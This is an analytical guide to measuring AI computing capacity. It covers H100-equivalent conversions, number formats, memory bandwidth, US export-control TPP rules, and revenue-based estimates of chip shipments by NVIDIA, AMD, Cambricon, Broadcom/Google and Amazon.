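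### H100-equivalents

Numbers of chips are a poor measure of capacity when models of chip differ so much. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. The H100-equivalent corrects for this:

H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion

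The divisor is the H100's dense 8-bit peak. For a mixed fleet, the analyst calculates H100e for each type of chip and adds the results. Epoch AI chose 8-bit precision because it is now widely used for inference and major laboratories also train with it.

| Chip | Peak dense 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 624 (integer) | 0.32 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 296 | 0.15 |
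| NVIDIA B200 | 4,500 | 2.27 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 4,500 (floating-point) | 2.27 |
| Google TPU v5e | 393 (integer) | 0.20 |
| Google TPU v5p | 918 (integer) | 0.46 |
| Google TPU v6e | 1,836 | 0.93 |
| Google TPU v7 | 4,614 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 560–800 (integer) | 0.28–0.40 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,560–1,600 (assumed) | 0.79–0.81 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 512 (integer) | 0.26 |

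By this table, 200,000 TPU v5e and 17,500 B200s are the same amount of compute, about 40,000 H100e.

The rows differ in reliability. The American designers publish their chips' peak ratings, although a B200 or B300 in one of NVIDIA's GB200 or GB300 systems is rated about 10% higher than the standalone chip shown here. Epoch AI found that ratings for the 910B vary by subtype. It found no 8-bit rating for the 910C, so it doubled the 16-bit one. The Siyuan 590's value comes from a single press article.

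Two errors are easy to make with specification sheets, and each changes the result by a factor of two. One is to mix dense and sparse ratings, because companies differ in which they publish, as Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) notes. This can be hard to spot, since the B200's dense 4-bit speed and sparse 8-bit speed are both 9,000 trillion operations per second. The other error is to count individual pieces of silicon when the rating is for a whole package. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the B200 and B300), but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so the number of packages was 3 million. Multiplying 6 million by 2.27 gives 13.6 million H100e instead of 6.8 million, and the difference is a third of Epoch's cumulative total for the world.

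### How the number format changes a total

For most chips, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so a fleet's size in H100s is about the same at 16 bits as at 8. The Siyuan 590 is an exception, at least on paper. Its reported speeds are 345 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 512 trillion operations per second at 8, a ratio of about 1.5. Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold 110,232 of them in 2025:

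- at 8 bits, 110,232 × 512 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 28,500 H100s
- at 16 bits, 110,232 × 345 ÷ 989 ≈ 38,500 H100s

The choice of format adds 35% to the fleet's measured size, but the two speeds come from different reports, so one may be wrong. Google's TPU v4 is a clearer example because Google rates it at 275 trillion operations per second in both formats. A hundred thousand TPU v4s equal 27,800 H100s at 16 bits and 13,900 at 8 bits.

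For chips that don't support 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed instead. That speed should still be divided by the H100's 8-bit speed, because these chips run no faster with shorter numbers. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed would double the result.

A chip's value in H100s also depends on whether the 8-bit numbers are floating-point or integer. *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a technical reference page, lists no 8-bit floating-point mode for the A100. A developer who trains in that format on H100s would have to use 16 bits on an A100, so each A100 would be worth 312 ÷ 1,979 = 0.16 H100s, half its value in the table. The B300, by contrast, is worth 2.27 H100s in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic but only about 0.15 in 8-bit integer arithmetic.

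The newest chips have a larger advantage over the H100 at 4 bits than at 8. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit FLOP/s for the B200, and NVIDIA rates the B300 at 13,500. The H100 has no 4-bit mode and has to process 4-bit numbers at 8 bits or more, so a B200 equals 4.5 H100s for this work and a B300 equals 6.8. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had shipped 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s by October 2025. Together, these chips equal 5.8 million H100s at 8 bits and 13.7 million at 4 bits. The larger figure applies only to work that tolerates 4-bit arithmetic, today mostly running trained models.

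An analyst who combines datasets should therefore check which number format each one uses. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts 16-bit FLOP/s, and the two-million-chip machine it projects for 2030 would reach 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. That is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per chip, ten times the rate of an H100, so the machine would equal about 20 million H100s.

### What peak speed leaves out

A chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies data. Its highest possible speed on a task is either its peak speed or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the task performs on each byte it reads, whichever is lower. Training and the processing of long prompts reuse each byte many times, but to write an answer, the chip has to read all of the model's active parameters from memory for every token (a word or part of a word). The investment firm Wing VC estimates in *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always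 Win* that writing an answer involves one or two operations per byte when a chip serves few users, while the chips are built for two or three hundred.

NVIDIA's H20, a version of the H100 weakened for sale in China, shows how much the choice of quantity matters. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads memory faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. If each chip runs a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits per parameter, for a single user, each token requires reading 70 gigabytes. The H100 can therefore produce at most 48 tokens per second, and the H20 at most 57. At two operations per parameter for each token, the H100 performs at most 6.7 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak.

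Operators raise utilisation by serving many users at once, since one pass through the parameters can then produce a token for each of them. In this example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users and, at around 300, produces 6.7 times as many tokens as the H20. This calculation ignores the memory taken up by the record that the chip keeps of each user's conversation. After loading the model, the H100 has 10 gigabytes left for these records and the H20 has 26, so a single H100 might not have room for 300 long conversations.

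According to analysts cited by Reuters, NVIDIA shipped about a million H20s in 2024. They amount to 150,000 H100e, which is a sensible figure for the training capacity they added but a badly misleading one for estimating how many conversations they could serve. By memory bandwidth, they equal 1.2 million H100s, which would be even more misleading as an estimate of training capacity.

Chips with the same H100e value can also differ in memory. The H200 counts as exactly one H100, but it has 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth. Whether arithmetic speed grows faster than bandwidth depends on the number format. From the H100 to the B200, bandwidth rose 2.4-fold, slightly more than 8-bit speed did. Wing VC writes that the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth widens with every generation, but for these two chips that is true only when the B200's 4-bit speed is compared with the H100's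 8-bit speed.

Large models don't fit on one chip, so operators split them across several, which have to exchange results. Links between chips have improved more slowly than arithmetic. The H100 is about three times as fast as the A100 at 16 bits, but its links to other chips in the same server are only 1.5 times as fast, at 900 gigabytes per second. A job that spends much of its time exchanging data gains less from the newer chip than the chips' H100e values would suggest.

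Software affects utilisation too. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a model developed on one chip may not run well on another without changes. AMD's MI300X has a peak of 1.3 H100e, but its owner gets that advantage only if the software for AMD chips is as good as NVIDIA's. SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark measures how fast trained models run on different chips. SemiAnalysis repeats the tests because software changes quickly make the results obsolete, according to *About InferenceX*.

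Epoch has begun to include some of these factors in its totals. Its Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, accounts for memory and for communication between chips. Epoch combined the index with its sales data and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If the index is right, the average unit of 8-bit compute became about 1.8 times as useful for this work. The index still describes what the hardware could do, so its growth doesn't show how much inference took place.

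### Total processing performance

US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced it to replace an earlier measure that also multiplied bits by operations. A chip's TPP is its peak dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, using whichever supported format gives the highest result. The H200, which has the same peak speeds as the H100, performs 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, as Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates. The result is the same at 8 bits because the speed doubles while the number of bits halves.

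Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,832 therefore gives its H100e value whenever speed doubles as the bits halve. The H20's TPP is 2,368, which again makes it 0.15 of an H100. The measures diverge for chips that don't follow this pattern, because TPP credits each chip with its best format:

| Chip | TPP | TPP relative to the H100 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 4,400 (16-bit) | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Siyuan 590 | 5,520 (16-bit) | 0.35 | 0.26 |
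| B200 | 36,000 (8-bit or 4-bit) | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| B300 | 54,000 (4-bit) | 3.41 | 2.27 |

A published TPP can also conflict with the chip speeds it should be calculated from. A report by the brokerage Bernstein gives a TPP of 4,493 for the Siyuan 590, which matches neither the value calculated from its reported 16-bit speed nor the one calculated from its 8-bit speed (512 × 8 = 4,096).

TPP was designed as a threshold for single chips. The 2023 rule combined it with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, one of the rule's limits applied to chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, and the H20's TPP is just below that. The United States nevertheless blocked exports of the H20 to China in April 2025. The chip's TPP had not changed, and TPP does not measure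 the memory bandwidth that made the chip valuable for inference.

A later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers both. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review for export to China only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, with 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of 20,800 and 6,000 gigabytes per second, and the B200 exceeds both limits. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that higher TPP makes training faster and cheaper, while more bandwidth allows larger models and better use of each chip.

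The same rule adds up TPP across shipments. For any product, the total TPP that an exporter sends to China may not exceed half the total it has shipped to American customers. Since the chips being compared are identical, their TPP cancels out and the rule in effect limits the number of chips. Adding up TPP makes a difference only for mixed fleets, where it leaves out the same things as H100e.

A TPP threshold can also remove chips from a total. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* counts only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4. The A100 qualifies with a TPP of 4,992, but the TPU v5e, at about 3,150, does not. The million H20s from 2024 are also excluded, although each can generate an answer for a single user faster than an H100.

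## Counting merchant chips from company revenue

To calculate a total in H100e, an analyst needs the number of chips of each model, which sellers rarely publish. Listed companies do have to publish their revenue, so Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA's and AMD's sales by dividing revenue by price:

chips of one model = reported revenue × hardware's share × that model's share ÷ average selling price

The best starting point is the narrowest revenue line that still includes all the accelerators. For NVIDIA, this is "Data Center compute", which excludes gaming chips and the networking equipment that connects accelerators. In 2024, about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion in this line came from software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI assumes 95–99% of the line is hardware. The analyst then splits the hardware revenue by chip model, relying mainly on executives' statements on earnings calls, and divides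 each part by that model's average price to estimate the number sold.

All of these inputs are uncertain. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results gives the estimated range.

### NVIDIA's fiscal 2025

NVIDIA's fiscal 2025 ended on 26 January 2025, so it nearly matches calendar 2024. Compute revenue was $102.3 billion. With Epoch AI's inputs, the calculation for the H100 and H200, which belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and for the China-only H20 is:

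- hardware revenue: $102.3 billion × 0.97 ≈ $99.2 billion
- H100 and H200: $99.2 billion × 0.80 ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.8 million chips
- H20: $99.2 billion × 0.13 ÷ $12,200 ≈ 1.06 million chips

The H100s and H200s add 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), while the H20s, which count as 0.15 H100e each, add only about 160,000. Chinese buyers paid more than $80,000 per H100e, nearly three times as much as other buyers.

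The H20 result is close to the figure of about 1 million that analysts gave Reuters. This is weaker support than it seems, because the same analysts put H20 revenue at just over $12 billion, or about $12,000 per chip, and may also have divided revenue by price to get their count.

The revenue shares should also add up to 100%. Hopper's 80% is a rounded figure for 2023 and 2024 together. With the H20's 13%, it leaves $6.9 billion for all other products, but Blackwell, the next generation, brought in $11 billion in the last quarter of the fiscal year alone. Subtracting $11 billion for Blackwell and $12.9 billion for the H20 leaves $75.3 billion for the H100 and H200, or 2.7 million chips. At about $37,000 per chip, Blackwell's revenue represents 300,000 chips, or 670,000 H100e. The corrected total for the year is about 3.5 million H100e.

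Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the price. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for Hopper chips in 2024. If Hopper's share was between 75% and 85% and hardware's share was between 95% and 99%, combining the extremes gives 2.3 to 3.4 million chips. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, a simulation would give about 2.4 to 3.2 million, because all three inputs are unlikely to push the count to the same extreme at once.

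The uncertainty in such a simulation's annual total depends partly on how often it draws a new price. If it draws one every quarter instead of once a year, high and low values partly cancel out, and the price error in the annual total is about half as large. But if the press reports behind the price range are all too high, every quarter is wrong in the same direction, and the narrower range understates the uncertainty.

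### Finding the average price

The method needs the seller's recorded revenue per chip shipped, which can differ from the price of a bare chip. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But Epoch AI's split of NVIDIA's revenue assigns about $126 billion to these chips. That would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, well above Huang's figure, or 4.2 million at $30,000, which is close to it. Some of the extra revenue probably came from other server parts that NVIDIA sold with the chips, so Epoch AI set its prices for 2024 and 2025 somewhat above those in press reports.

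NVIDIA sells most Blackwell chips in racks of 72, called NVL72, so analysts estimate the price of a chip from the price of a rack. SemiAnalysis estimates $3.2–3.5 million for a rack with B200s, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU. That includes networking equipment, which NVIDIA reports separately. Epoch AI uses networking's share of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in one quarter, 18%, as a rough upper limit, and subtracting it leaves $36,000–40,000. HSBC's lower estimate of $2.6 million per rack works out to $36,000 per GPU before any deduction. Epoch AI widens the range to $33,000–42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

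The last column below divides the midpoint of each price range by the chip's H100e value.

| Chip | Price range in Epoch AI's estimates | Approximate price per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | $39,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $31,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $26,000 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $82,000 |
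| B200 in a rack | $33,000–42,000 | $16,000 |
| B300 in a rack | $38,000–49,000 | $19,000 |
| AMD MI300X | $10,000–15,000 | $9,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590, 2025 | about $8,500 | $33,000 |

A billion dollars buys about nine times as much 8-bit compute in MI300Xs as in H20s, so an analyst has to split a company's total revenue by chip model before converting it into H100 equivalents (H100e).

Executives sometimes give a chip's revenue in dollars, which is better evidence than an estimated share. NVIDIA's compute revenue was $43.03 billion in the quarter to October 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. VectorShift's summary of the earnings call gives about $2 billion for Hopper and $50 million for the H20. If 97% of the compute revenue came from hardware, subtracting these two amounts leaves $39.7 billion for Blackwell. The B300 accounted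 for two-thirds of Blackwell revenue, so at the midpoint prices NVIDIA sold about 610,000 B300s and 360,000 B200s. Together they equal 2.2 million H100e, more than 60% of the total for all of fiscal 2025.

### Dies and packages

An analyst can also test the method against Huang's remarks in October 2025, after converting his 6 million Blackwell dies (single pieces of silicon) into 3 million packages. Each Blackwell package has two dies, and Huang counted each die as a GPU, according to the small print on his slide: "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip" (Rubin is the generation after Blackwell). His Hopper figure needs no correction because an H100 package has only one processor die.

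Blackwell had still sold 25% fewer packages than Hopper, but the press repeated the larger Blackwell number. Sun (2025) reported 6 million Blackwell GPUs alongside 4 million Hoppers, which makes it look as if Blackwell had already sold 50% more.

Revenue can reveal this kind of mistake even without the footnotes. Sun also reported that NVIDIA expected to deliver 20 million units and earn $500 billion from Blackwell and Rubin. If both figures cover the same products, 20 million packages would bring in only $25,000 each, well below the price range for a B200. Ten million packages would bring in $50,000 each, close to the price of a whole rack divided by its number of GPUs. The rack is the right comparison because the $500 billion includes networking, according to Wccftech.

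### The test against NVIDIA's count

Epoch AI compared its model with Huang's figures for shipments outside China up to October 2025:

| | Model | NVIDIA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200), million | 4.3 | 4 | +8% |
| Blackwell packages, million | 2.54 | 3 | −15% |
| Both, million H100e | 10.1 | 10.8 | −7% |

The two errors partly cancel out in H100e. The Hopper result isn't an independent test, because Epoch AI took Huang's statement into account when it set Hopper prices. Blackwell is the better test, and the method's estimate there was within 15%.

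Rounding could explain the difference for Hopper but not for Blackwell. The model's 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, which an executive would have rounded to 5 million. Epoch AI suggests three other causes: it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, its Blackwell prices may be too high, or NVIDIA may have sold more of the cheaper variants than the model assumes.

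The first cause probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall of 460,000 Blackwell chips. Removing the 300,000 surplus Hoppers would free about $8.4 billion of revenue, enough for some 210,000 Blackwell chips. At the midpoint prices, the model's Blackwell chips cost $39,400 on average. If the average were about $36,000 and the $8.4 billion were also counted as Blackwell revenue, the model would match NVIDIA's 3 million. Cheaper variants could easily account for that 8% price error.

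Revenue from other products can also inflate the Hopper count. Epoch AI ignores sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre GPU, so any L40 revenue is counted as Hopper revenue. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023, which would inflate the count by around 100,000 Hoppers.

### NVIDIA's disclosures in 2026

In May, NVIDIA (2026) made the first step of the calculation harder by dividing revenue by customer instead of into compute and networking. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and "ACIE" covers AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. NVIDIA's table of earlier quarters also uses the new categories. These figures may help show who buys the chips, but each category mixes accelerators with networking equipment.

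For the quarter to April, NVIDIA still reported compute and networking revenue separately, at $60.4 billion and $14.8 billion. Its next results (NVIDIA, 2026) give $89.0 billion for the data centre as a whole. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief, Colette Kress, said networking revenue had grown 18% from the previous quarter. That puts networking at about $17.5 billion and compute at about $71.5 billion. Data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. If networking's share stayed at 20%, compute revenue was about $86 billion.

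Networking was only 11% of data-centre revenue in fiscal 2025. An analyst who still subtracted 11% for networking in the latest quarter would overstate compute revenue by about 11% and count some of the growth in cable and switch sales as growth in chip sales.

Other products now also complicate the compute line. NVIDIA earned more than $5 billion in the twelve months to July from its Grace processors, which are CPUs rather than accelerators. That is about 2% of compute revenue, but NVIDIA expects CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028 and has started to sell its next CPU, Vera, on its own. It also sells racks of inference chips based on technology from the start-up Groq, and some agreements with cloud providers now entitle it to a share of their rental income. NVIDIA receives that income for years after the sale, so dividing it by a chip price would overstate the number of chips.

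Rubin is a harder problem because the new generation needs a new price. It brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October, its first in production. At the midpoint price of a B200, that would be about 540,000 chips. But NVIDIA's August call suggests a much higher price. Kress put the company's potential revenue at $40 billion for each gigawatt of Rubin systems, and she said that a planned campus of 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. If that number applies to Rubin, the revenue per GPU is:

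4.25 × $40 billion ÷ 1.5 million ≈ $113,000

At that price, $20 billion corresponds to only about 175,000 GPUs. The true number is probably higher, because the $40 billion includes networking, CPUs and Groq-based chips, which not every customer will buy. Until there is better evidence of Rubin's price, the GPU count is uncertain by about a factor of three.

NVIDIA's sales forecasts don't provide a reliable chip count either. Its October 2025 forecast of $500 billion covered 2025 and 2026 and included networking. In March, NVIDIA (2026) raised the forecast to at least $1 trillion for 2025 through 2027, which excludes networking, according to *Nvidia sales opportunity for Blackwell, Rubin chips more than $1 trillion* (Nellis and Cherney, 2026). Excluding networking from both, the second forecast is more than twice the first, but it also covers an extra year.

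Prices will change again in fiscal 2028, when NVIDIA plans to pass on higher component costs. NVIDIA also expects revenue to grow by about 75% that year. If its average price rose by 10%, the number of chips would grow by only about 59% (1.75 ÷ 1.10 = 1.59).

Disclosures about a single product or market can still be useful. Kress said that H200s sold to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, so Nvidia earned less than $890 million from them. At Hopper's average price for 2025, that is fewer than 35,000 chips.

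### AMD

AMD reports one revenue figure for its data-centre business, which includes both Instinct accelerators and EPYC server processors. It doesn't regularly say how much comes from each, so analysts have to estimate accelerator revenue first. Epoch AI based its 2024 estimate on AMD's statements that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion for the year and that MI300 series revenue exceeded $1 billion in the second quarter. It filled in the other quarters by assuming that Instinct's share of data-centre revenue rose steadily from about 30% to 47%.

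The annual total is still fairly easy to convert into chips. The El Capitan supercomputer took 44,500 MI300As, which account for about $0.3 billion at the $6,000–7,500 each derived from its public contract. The remaining $4.7 billion would buy between 310,000 and 470,000 MI300Xs, or about 380,000 at the midpoint price. This ignores a small number of older chips. At 1.3 H100e each, 380,000 MI300Xs equal about 500,000 H100e.

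If the analyst had used AMD's whole data-centre revenue of $12.6 billion, the estimate would have more than doubled, to about a million chips.

The estimates for 2025 are less certain. US export controls and poor demand for the MI325X reduced Instinct sales in the first half of the year, and the MI350 series raised them again in the third quarter. For that quarter, Epoch AI's methodology puts Instinct's share of the $4.34 billion in data-centre revenue at 35–50% in one place and 40–53% in another. Its estimates of Instinct revenue range from $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion. Even if every chip was an MI350X, which sells for $22,000–25,000, AMD could have sold between 60,000 and 109,000 chips. Any sales of the cheaper MI325X would raise the number.

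### Cambricon

The Chinese company Cambricon publishes unit sales as well as revenue, so the price per chip is an output of the calculation instead of an input. According to Epoch AI, its annual report for 2025 gives sales of 117,436 units across all products. Some of these are edge chips, which are embedded in devices outside data centres and provide almost no AI compute.

To remove them, Epoch AI first estimated their price from 2024 data. The report's growth rates imply that Cambricon produced 25,042 units in 2024 and sold 38,943. Epoch AI treats the units produced as Siyuan 590 accelerators, which matches outside estimates of 25,000–26,000, and assumes that the other 13,901 units sold were edge chips. Edge revenue was 6.54 million yuan, so each of these chips cost about 471 yuan, or roughly $65. In 2025, edge revenue was 3.39 million yuan:

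- edge chips: 3.393 million ÷ 471 ≈ 7,200
- Siyuan 590s: 117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232

Assigning all 2024 production to the Siyuan 590 is a strong assumption, because the production figure covers every product line. Some independent evidence supports the result. Cambricon's largest customer, thought to be ByteDance, provided 79% of its revenue that year and reportedly bought about 20,000 of the accelerators, which is 80% of 25,042.

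The 2025 figure depends much less on these assumptions. Doubling the assumed price of edge chips would raise the estimated number of Siyuan 590s by only 3%. Edge chips matter more when measuring growth. Total unit sales tripled in 2025, while sales of the Siyuan 590 grew 4.4-fold, so the raw totals miss much of the increase in compute.

Dividing revenue from data-centre products by the number of Siyuan 590s gives an average price of about 58,800 yuan in 2025, 26% higher than in 2024. Part of this revenue comes from complete servers, so the price of the chip alone may be lower. An analyst who applied the 2024 price to Cambricon's 2025 revenue would have estimated about 139,000 chips.

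Bloomberg reported a target of 500,000 units for 2026, of which up to 300,000 would be Siyuan 590s and their successor, the Siyuan 690. Epoch AI's summary table lists all 500,000 as these two models, which overstates the target for advanced chips by at least two-thirds.

### Signs of a bad estimate

Some mistakes are visible from an estimate's inputs, before checking the result against anything else:

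- The estimate applies list prices, or the prices that small buyers pay, to bulk buyers. Apple reportedly paid $3.7–4 million per rack of B300s, while HSBC estimates a typical price of $3 million. Using Apple's price for a hyperscaler would miss about a fifth of its chips.
- It confuses fiscal and calendar years. NVIDIA's fiscal 2025 is mostly calendar 2024. Compute revenue was $102 billion in that year and about $162 billion in fiscal 2026, so using the wrong one for calendar 2025 would leave out more than a third of the chips.
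- It divides chip revenue by the price of a whole server. SemiAnalysis put an eight-GPU H100 server at about $34,000 per GPU in 2023, of which the GPU itself was $24,000. Dividing NVIDIA's Hopper revenue for fiscal 2025 by $34,000 gives 2.3 million chips instead of 2.8 million. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers, so NVIDIA never receives much of the difference.
- It uses a revenue line with a misleading name. NVIDIA's "Compute & Networking" segment earned $106 billion in the quarter to October 2026, over 20% more than the likely revenue from compute alone.
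- It compares quarters of different lengths. NVIDIA forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, 12% more than in the previous one, but that quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would grow by only about 4%.

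## Counting custom accelerators

Dividing revenue by price can only count chips that are sold, and a company that builds chips for its own data centres doesn't sell them. Google's spending on its TPUs is included in its capital expenditure, along with buildings, networks and NVIDIA's chips. That total rose from $52 billion in 2024 to $91–93 billion in 2025. Google also rents out TPUs, but dividing rental income by a chip price doesn't give a chip count. Amazon's Trainium poses the same problem.

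Analysts can estimate the number of custom accelerators in three ways. They can look for the sale in the chip supplier's accounts, rely on the owner's statements and known data centres, or count the output of a scarce manufacturing step that every large accelerator needs.

### Broadcom's accounts

Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs. Broadcom turns that into a physical design, orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC and sells them to Google, so the missing sale appears in Broadcom's revenue. Epoch AI works from this figure. In Broadcom's fiscal 2025, which ended on 2 November 2025:

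- AI chip revenue: about $20 billion, including networking chips
- custom accelerators: $20 billion × 0.65 = $13 billion
- Google's part: $13 billion × 0.90 ≈ $12 billion

The 65% comes from Broadcom's executives, but nobody has disclosed Google's share, so it has to be estimated. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, so Meta had to report its 2024 payments to Broadcom, which were about $987 million. Subtracting that from Broadcom's $8–8.5 billion of custom-accelerator revenue that year leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. If Google's spending on TPUs then grew as fast as its capital expenditure, it reached $12–13 billion in 2025. Other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion.

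The price of a TPU is also confidential, so Epoch AI builds it up from the cost of the processor silicon, the memory, the packaging and smaller parts such as the circuit board. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price that remains after manufacturing costs:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin. The last column below is based on Epoch AI's median prices.

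| Chip | Manufacturing cost | Median price to Google | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | $13,600 |
| TPU v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | $12,900 |
| TPU v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | $4,400 |
| TPU v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | $5,100 |

The last input is how Google divided its spending among the models. Suppose it spent 50% on the v6e, 25% on the v5p and 25% on the v7:

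- v6e: $6 billion ÷ $4,100 ≈ 1.46 million chips
- v5p: $3 billion ÷ $6,000 = 500,000 chips
- v7: $3 billion ÷ $12,000 = 250,000 chips

That is 2.2 million chips, which happen to equal about 2.2 million H100e. Other splits of the same $12 billion give different results:

| Share of spending on v6e / v5p / v7 | Chips, million | H100e, million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
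| 30% / 20% / 50% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 30% / 50% / 20% | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Shifting spending between the v6e and the v7 changes the chip count a lot but total compute very little, because the two cost about the same per H100e. The v5p costs more than twice as much per H100e, so its share of spending affects total compute the most. A v7 share of half would be implausible for 2025, because the chip entered production only in the second half of the year.

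Epoch AI's own revision in January 2026 had a similar effect. On the advice of experts, Epoch AI assumed lower margins for Broadcom and faster changeovers to new models, with the v5e gone by the end of 2024. According to Epoch AI, the estimated number of TPUs rose by 5% and their compute by 36%. A dollar spent on the v6e buys about three times as much 8-bit compute as one spent on the v5e, so a small change in the assumed dates can add a lot of compute to the estimate.

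The margin is a larger source of error in the chip count. Epoch AI's range is 50–65%, which gives 1.8 to 2.6 million chips with the first split above and mid-range costs. Broadcom's statements narrow this only slightly. During 2025, its executives said custom accelerators had lower margins than the rest of the business, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026, Tan rejected an analyst's suggestion of 45–50% and said the margin would be close to that of Broadcom's other chips, which suggests 60–65%.

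Estimates of the v7's price also vary. One semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000, The Information reported $12,000, and another analyst estimated $13,000. At $8,000, the first split would contain 125,000 more chips and 13% more compute. The v7's price will matter more in 2026, when most of the spending goes to it.

Older forecasts are little help as a check. In 2024, Arete Research expected Broadcom to ship 1.3 million accelerators of all kinds in 2025, well below the lowest figure the margin range allows for TPUs alone.

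### TPUs sold outside Google

Until 2025, Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs. Epoch AI reports that Google and Broadcom have since decided to sell them to outside buyers such as the AI developer Anthropic and other cloud companies, with deliveries probably starting in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* attributes a "huge increase" in TPU shipments that year to demand from both Google and outside buyers.

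These sales make Google's share of Broadcom's revenue an unreliable guide to the number of TPUs. HSBC expects Google to provide 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. If some of the other 22% comes from TPUs that Broadcom sells directly to Anthropic, an analyst who estimates TPU sales as 78% of that revenue will miss them. If Google buys chips from Broadcom and resells them, adding Google's sales to Broadcom's would count the same chips twice.

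The average price also changes. Epoch AI plans to adjust its figures for the cost of TPUs to reflect what all customers pay. That suits an estimate of spending, but a chip count based on Broadcom's revenue still has to use Broadcom's price, because Broadcom doesn't receive Google's markup on resold chips. If an outside customer buys complete racks, the revenue also includes other parts, as it does for NVIDIA.

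Epoch AI's estimate for the first quarter of 2026 uses these assumptions. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI chip revenue for its quarter from February to early May, with about 40% from networking. That leaves $6.42 billion for custom accelerators, and Epoch AI assigned 85% of it, or $5.46 billion, to Google. If TPUs made up 90%, the extra $320 million would buy about 27,000 v7s. After spreading revenue over calendar quarters, Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom shipped 441,000 TPUs from January to March (90% range 261,000 to 628,000), including 310,000 v7s. That total is lower than the quarterly average of about 550,000 in the 2025 example above, but it equals about 840,000 H100e, about 55% more than that year's average quarter.

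### Amazon's Trainium2

Suppliers' accounts are less useful for counting Amazon's chips. Amazon has its own chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and the two outside firms that help with Trainium, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from it than Broadcom does from the TPU. Epoch AI therefore based its estimate on data centres. In early January 2026, it published an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, about 1.8 times the actual number, which Amazon disclosed on 5 February as just over 1.4 million. Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure in March.

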